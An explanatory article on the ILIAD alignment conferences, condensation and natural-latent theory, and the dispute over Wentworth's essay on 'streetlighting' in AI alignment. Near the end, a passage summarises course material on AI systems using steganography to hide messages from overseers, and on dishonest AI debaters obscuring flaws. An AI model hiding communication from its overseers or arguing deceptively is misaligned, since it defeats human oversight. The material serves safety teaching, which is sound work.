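Demski described the convergence as a personal impression of a pattern "only glimpsed murkily", and acknowledged that others might not share it. One commenter had noticed something similar for months, listing condensation, natural latents, category theory and imprecise probability, but could not say what they had in common. An ILIAD organiser, who was hardly an independent witness, replied that the conference had begun from the same feeling. The researchers also had existing ties to one another. Garrabrant and Eisenstat are both co-authors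 of a paper on factored space models, a more general version of finite factored sets. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of the field, lists that paper, condensation and natural latents under one agenda with an estimated one to ten full-time researchers, a group small enough that its members could easily come to feel that their ideas were merging.

The link between condensation and natural latents, at least, has now been proved. In March 2026, two researchers at a residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad showed how to turn each into the other. Putting a natural latent in a notebook with every tag, and giving each observation its own notebook, produces a condensation. In the other direction, the shared notebooks of a condensation together form a weaker kind of natural latent, which can be recovered from all but one of the observations, though not always from any single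 observation. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensation, which supports Demski's description of Eisenstat's work as an extension of Wentworth's. The link is less surprising than one between distant fields would be, because Eisenstat's paper had already noted that the two theories were similar.

In April 2026, Kirchner tried condensation on real language models by extracting features from a model's internal activity, giving each a set of tags based on the words it correlated with, and calculating the score. Kirchner compared sparse autoencoders, which look for features that are rarely active, with principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, and with random directions. On artificial data containing seven hidden concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also scored best on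 the opening words of children's stories, by a smaller margin.

The autoencoder did much worse than the older method when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier in the prompt. With only four yes-or-no features, the autoencoder used each to detect a single word, while the older method made broad divisions that covered the whole list. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing every word separately. Kirchner attributed this to treating positions in a passage as the observations. The theory leaves that choice open, much as it requires Alice and Bob to agree beforehand on how to divide their world. Kirchner also said the experiments had not tested the objectivity theorem, which would require training two autoencoders separately and checking whether they found the same concepts with the same tags.

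Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, acknowledged that the strongest results are still narrow. The worked example uses biased dice. Each observation is the sum of a few rolls, and each die contributes to many observations, so two good condensations should both recover the biases. Eisenstat called this example artificial and asked for better ones. One obstacle is that the theorems match latent variables one to one only if the variables are well separated in scale. In a picture of a tree, the tree's position and the shape of a large branch may be too close in scale to be matched this way.

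A random walk raises a similar problem. Two people might summarise it by recording its position at different times. Their variables won't match one to one, although each could estimate any one of the other's variables from a few of their own. Eisenstat suggested that such looser correspondences might be enough to count as agreement, but did not yet know how far the idea extends.

All of this work concerns concepts. It is unclear whether Demski has rewritten the theory of agents in Eisenstat's framework, or whether Petersen's unification has progressed. One reader of Demski's explainer doubted that such mathematics would help with alignment at all. In this reader's experience, the frameworks were too general to make progress on, their theorems relied on questionable assumptions that made them easy to misread, and they ignored important factors such as how much computation is needed. Demski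 admits that condensation ignores computation. The complaint about generality is harder to defend now that Kirchner has calculated scores for real models, though nobody has yet used the scores to make a model safer.

### Other first-hand accounts

Few other participants seem to have written about what they gained from either meeting. Hoogland mentioned ILIAD only in passing, without describing what came of it. Groundless, a research group, reported that ILIAD had accepted its paper MoSSAIC, which proposes a common framework for several accounts of how AI could become dangerous. BlueDot, a training organisation, later included the paper in a technical AI safety course. At least one submission to the Proceedings therefore found readers beyond the conference, though this does not show what attendees gained from the week at Lighthaven.

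Critical accounts by attendees are even rarer. Lorxus's complaint was about not getting in. Attendees who found the sessions unproductive or saw no convergence have had little reason to write about it, so Demski's impression may be more favourable than the typical one. Wentworth wrote about the 2024 conference at some length, but mainly to criticise the rest of the alignment field.

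## The dispute over what ILIAD showed about the alignment field

John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024, four months after leading a track at the first conference. It opens with an old joke. A policeman asks a drunk man who is looking for his keys under a streetlight if he is sure he lost them there. The man replies that he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. Wentworth uses "streetlighting" to mean working on problems because they are easy, not because they matter most. He believed that most people in AI safety were doing it.

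Wentworth did not try to prove this. He said a proof would take hundreds of pages, linked to older posts criticising particular research programmes, and apologised to the people he was about to insult. He focused on why streetlighting happens and how to stop it, and used the ILIAD crowd as his example of people who avoid it. One commenter remembered him explaining part of the argument around a fire pit at the conference, so he held at least some of these views before the conference ended.

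### Selection for easy problems

Wentworth imagined two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors its overseers rely on. She comes to understand why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. They can easily see his results but can hardly measure whether they make anyone safer. Over time the field fills with researchers like Bob, even if everyone in it is sincere.

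Wentworth thought something similar happened at AI companies. In his view, a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly and needs a safety strategy will tend to favour whichever expert's theory is most compatible with speed.

One commenter thought Wentworth was far too confident that Bob's work was useless. Theorists have found worst-case objections to debate, but a patchwork of imperfect methods might still work well enough. ILIAD's organisers evidently saw some value in debate, since they added it to the topics for ODYSSEY the following year. Another commenter thought Alice and Bob had both chosen sensibly, because she had moved to where she could help and he was making incremental progress.

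A more basic objection came from a reviewer, apparently the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa, who gave the essay −4 points in LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2024. The reviewer thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was the right way to prioritise, because people should take into account how tractable a problem is. Kwa had made the same point when the essay came out, adding that theorists do not agree on what the hard problems are. Paul Christiano, for example, once listed 27 disagreements with the account given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. Most theorists must therefore be wrong about something important. Researchers who don't know which hard problems matter might as well start with tractable ones, and those who refuse to may spend years on the wrong hard problem. Kwa guessed that this refusal had done as much damage as streetlighting.

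Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, agreed that most prosaic work was streetlighting but thought Wentworth was comparing a real field with an ideal one. Gao argued that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. Gao gave the example of language researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching while others were making them work.

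Wentworth accepted that 90% of anything is bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work was also the most popular, and that little of it would still be useful once someone had solved the rest of the problem. Gao replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI research too, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and almost nobody noticed an important early paper on how models improve with scale. He said interpretability might likewise turn out to be a first step or a dead end. Wentworth largely agreed. He did not count interpretability as prosaic alignment, and thought it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. This narrows his criticism considerably, because interpretability is a large part of the research on today's models.

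### Flinching from hard ones

Wentworth thought newcomers drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them, so selection did not explain everything. His third character, Carol, briefly wonders how to supervise an AI without trusting the sensors at all. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she goes back to something easier. She finds a reason only afterwards, such as that the easier version will make useful marginal progress, or that near-term AIs will solve the harder one.

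When one reader asked whether this really happens, another answered "Yes, absolutely", and said that five years earlier people had openly admitted to choosing easier work because they needed to eat. Those people knew what they were doing, so their behavior is closer to selection than to flinching. A commenter who teaches problem solving, and sometimes deliberately makes students hit the wall, said they tend to go quiet, which seems to be when the real thinking begins.

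The flinching model is also very hard to test. Wentworth wrote that someone argued out of one rationalisation will promptly find another, so a researcher with a good reason for doing prosaic work looks the same as one with a bad reason. Another critic called this "armchair psychologizing" about why opponents disagree.

### Physicists, footholds and the ILIAD crowd

Wentworth's remedy was to find people who don't flinch from the hard problems because they can see a way forward. In his experience, these were mostly physicists. He said the work required roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, and that a doctorate in most other technical fields, including machine learning, did not give the same general skill. He has only an undergraduate degree himself, and said the skills mattered rather than the certificate. He gave the people at ILIAD as an example, saying that they saw ways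 to approach the hard problems and that many were making progress. He added that people other than theorists could do this too.

The LessWrong user aysja doubted that the hard parts of alignment call for a physicist's kind of ability, and suggested they might depend more on a willingness to stay confused for years, as Darwin and Einstein did before they had publishable results. Wentworth replied that he had meant a large stock of applied mathematics more than raw intelligence. He said people usually get started on a problem by noticing that it resembles one they already know and borrowing the tools that worked there. This makes his claim more plausible, but it also makes physics less special, because mathematicians, statisticians and economists have large stocks of tools too.

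Others doubted that recruiting physicists would be productive. One reader asked whether Wentworth had checked if physics postdocs make progress on the core problems or just stay stuck for longer. The same reader asked whether anything had come of the ILIAD meeting six months later. The meeting led to the first Proceedings, but by Wentworth's standards this is little evidence of progress, because Bob also had tangible results.

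The conference could show that enough people were interested in these problems to fill a venue and that they wanted to talk to one another, but not that a background in physics helps people make progress. The attendees were a selected group, and Wentworth's own story of Alice implies that people who tried the hard problems and got nowhere would mostly have left the field, so they would not have been at Lighthaven, whatever they had studied. The remaining theorists will look confident even if most people who try theory fail. Testing the claim would require introducing physicists and, say, machine-learning graduates to the same problems, following all of them, including those who quit, and having someone who didn't know their backgrounds judge the results. Wentworth, who works on one of the theories presented at ILIAD, was judging both which problems were central and who was making headway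 on them.

One commenter argued that pure theory lacks reliable feedback, so researchers can't tell whether they are approaching something useful or just producing elegant mathematics. The commenter quoted Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, on how badly people reason through long abstract arguments without regularly checking them against reality. Someone replied that Wentworth's own work on natural abstractions was an exception, because different neural networks do seem to learn similar representations. The first commenter accepted that the mathematics might be right, but thought it very unlikely that advanced AIs would use natural abstractions widely enough for anyone to find the AIs' goals and replace them.

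Another critic called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and complained that it sometimes assumes that an AI has unlimited computing power or that there is a sharp boundary between its decisions and the world. A defender replied that machine-learning theorists make the same idealisations. The standard proof that neural networks can approximate any function ignores how much computing power is needed, and agent foundations researchers are among the few who have tried to do without the boundary. This is a fair defence of the method, but the feedback is still missing. Another reader quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who wrote in 2017 that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Hoogland has used the same history to argue for building the theory sooner.

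The reviewer who gave the essay +4 points had a different reservation about hard problems. They found the accounts of streetlighting and flinching insightful, but thought people with good enough research taste could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity. They saw alignment as a deep science to develop, not just one big problem to solve. Much of what people discussed at ILIAD fits that description, including the theory of how networks learn. If the reviewer is right, Wentworth's admiration for the ILIAD crowd may have been justified, but not for the reason he gave.

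### Student groups and separate venues

Wentworth blamed the state of the field mainly on recruitment through university groups for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. He thought these groups had been the main way into alignment, and that they attracted fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates who did not know enough to see where they could make progress. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study.

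A commenter who evidently helps run MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, called this picture "quite wrong". Only about 20% of participants in its last four or so rounds were undergraduates. In the latest round, student groups were the sixth-largest source of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. These figures count against Wentworth, but the ranking covers what led people to apply, so someone who first heard of alignment in a student club and applied years later on a friend's advice would appear under recommendations.

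Vanessa Kosoy, one of the announced speakers in 2024, liked the essay but offered another explanation. She argued that when MIRI, which had pioneered agent foundations, in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that the whole approach was doomed, and that MIRI's extreme pessimism sapped the motivation of others. She also thought MIRI had been poorly organised and something of an echo chamber, and had neglected earlier research out of hubris.

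Wentworth's last proposal was for the newly recruited physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, because he feared they would otherwise absorb its researchers' preference for easy problems. He thought ILIAD had already achieved this separation to a very limited extent, and wanted more dedicated venues. But MIRI was also a dedicated venue, and according to Kosoy, isolation had been part of its trouble. ILIAD's organisers were meanwhile trying to make the field less isolated by using the Proceedings to connect it with academia.

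A physics PhD student asked in the comments how to start in the field, worrying that MATS would lead to streetlighting. Some readers recommended MATS anyway, to learn about the field and argue with people in it. A commenter named Tsvi objected that it would use up the student's energy and surround them with people who expected streetlighting. The commenter from MATS replied that good mentors and critical peers were extremely valuable to a beginner, but agreed that newcomers should not have to write competitive grant applications so early. Another reader suggested the PIBBSS fellowship.

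### The organiser's answer

Gietelink Oldenziel first replied with a parody. Wentworth had told a story about a hypothetical chief executive called Sam, so Gietelink Oldenziel told one about a physicist called John, who must choose between careful engagement and provocative dismissal. John picks dismissal because careful engagement would require him to understand what other researchers are doing. Gietelink Oldenziel ended the comment by saying he was glad that Wentworth had enjoyed ILIAD.

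In a longer, more serious post, Gietelink Oldenziel said he shared some of Wentworth's worries about the field and was flattered by the praise, but felt "ambivalent" about seeing ILIAD drawn into an "alignment culture war". He thought blanket dismissals were silly. He found sparse autoencoders exciting and called research on debate and delegated oversight vitally important. He thought alarming demonstrations of what AI can do had probably influenced policy more than long conceptual essays had. He added that even talking to Claude about its feelings might prove valuable, since alignment is ultimately about an AI's attitudes, and that any sound theory of deep learning would need experiments in mainstream machine learning.

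He still believed that mathematical approaches were neglected, tractable and important, perhaps crucial. But he admitted that theory might produce results too late or not at all, while prosaic methods succeeded, and that any success would come from engaging with ordinary, practical research. He thought Wentworth's dismissal was unfair and uninformed, and that it would antagonise people and make theory harder to promote. He also saw contempt for mainstream work hardening among some people around LessWrong as that community lost influence.

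He ended with a comment from Adam Shai, a computational mechanics researcher and another announced speaker at ILIAD. Shai wrote that people who disagree with the mainstream must show that they are right or do the work better themselves. He said that turning an idea into an experiment or model helps persuade others and is one of the main ways researchers can find out whether they have fooled themselves. Shai disagreed with much of the mainstream approach but admired it for actually doing things, and he warned theorists against becoming permanent outsiders who say interesting things but make no real progress.

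Kosoy agreed that prosaic research is valuable, but thought one more researcher would do the most good working on theory, because far fewer people work on it. She thought the prospects were poor without significant progress on foundations, however much interpretability research people did. She shared Wentworth's concern that theory would struggle to attract people and money as the field grew, though she thought he could have softened his tone without losing much. She and Gietelink Oldenziel both wanted more theory. They differed mainly over whether attacking everyone else would help to get it, and over how much can be achieved without it.

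Some readers defended the harshness. One asked why Gietelink Oldenziel called the dismissal uninformed, when Wentworth had openly chosen not to argue for it. Another thought most alignment researchers had never understood the obstacles that would defeat their plans. This commenter counted singular learning theory, one of ILIAD's subjects, among the approaches working at the wrong level, and compared studying a mind this way to trying to learn arithmetic from a calculator's transistors. Someone replied that a clever AI could exploit whatever people failed to understand at the lower level. So people who agree that most of the field is streetlighting may still disagree about whether parts of ILIAD were too.

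The essay still divided readers a year later. LessWrong's annual vote in the winter of 2025–26 covered posts from 2024, and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* counted 671 nominated posts and 94 reviewers. In January 2026, *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review* asked for more reviews, especially critical ones, of the leading posts and linked to Wentworth's, which was apparently among them. The reviewer who gave the essay −4 largely stood by the earlier objection about tractability, but agreed that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. It is unclear whether Wentworth has changed his mind.

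### The residency, the Intensive and the Fellowship

In late 2025, Iliad itself began recruiting researchers. It advertised a pilot residency with PIBBSS for researchers in mathematics, physics and related fields, with applications due by 2 November. According to *PIBBSS research residency 2026*, each resident would work with a mentor to turn their existing expertise into a research proposal. Iliad would then help them seek outside funding, in some cases to start new research groups. In its *Announcement* of two further programmes, the Intensive and the Fellowship, Iliad described them as an evolution of this pilot.

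| | Residency pilot | Intensive | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks | Four weeks, or three in August 2026 | Three months, or 11 weeks for the October 2026 intake |
| Place | London or remote | London or Berkeley | London or the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Work | A research proposal, with a mentor | A taught course | Research with a mentor |
| Support | $6,000 to $15,000, by seniority | $5,000 in total for travel and housing | $6,000 a month for travel and housing in the autumn |

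*Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025) gives the residency's terms. *Announcing Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* states that Iliad would choose people for the autumn programmes by "estimated mathematical strength". Wentworth would presumably approve of the criterion, but Iliad traced the programmes to its own pilot, not to his essay.

The Intensive's admission standard is also much lower than Wentworth's. It took 16 of 40 applicants in April 2026, and Iliad was mainly looking for people with degrees in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. One prospective applicant, who had taken university courses in calculus and probability and was teaching themselves the rest, learned that they would probably have got into the April cohort. The Fellowship's standard is closer to his, since competitive candidates have a PhD, postdoctoral experience or the equivalent.

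Students on the Intensive spend about six and a half hours a day on lectures, reading, discussion, coding and mathematical exercises, with a new topic each day. The April course covered singular learning theory, computational mechanics, agent foundations and natural latents. It also covered machine-learning engineering, reinforcement learning and how AI companies align their models in practice, so it was not the separate intellectual world that Wentworth had wanted for physicists.

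The level of mathematics is high for a month-long course. One day is on steganography, the hiding of secret messages inside innocent-looking text, which two AI systems might use to evade their overseers. Students study a proof that perfect concealment requires

H(M) ≤ H(K),

where M is the hidden message and K is a random key that the two sides share. The key must be at least as unpredictable as the message. On another day they prove that, in an idealised debate, a judge with limited time can settle any question that a computer could answer using a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. They then study why real debaters may fall short, for example because a dishonest one can make an argument too tangled for its opponent to find the flaw.

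Iliad (2026) published the April course materials, which about 20 people contributed to, along with a summary of the feedback. Participants generally liked the course and recommended it, though the teaching was uneven and some weren't convinced by the choice of topics. One reader objected to the introduction to agency. It started from the idea that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. Its conclusion was that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it were maximising a utility function. The reader had published an argument against that conclusion and was surprised to find no mention of it.

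The residency has at least one published result, the proof connecting condensation with natural latents. It is unclear what the Fellowship has produced. Its first cohort was due to run from June to August 2026 and the next until 4 December, and Iliad (2026) added three more to start before the end of the year. It explained that "timelines are short", meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon, so the field needs new people quickly. One of Wentworth's commenters had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise, arguing that with five years or less to go, researchers should stick to current methods because AI companies won't adopt a new paradigm in time. Iliad has also advertised for an outreach specialist to recruit mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, and for a chief technology officer to build tools that automate research. If those tools work, theory may need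 less time than the commenter assumed.
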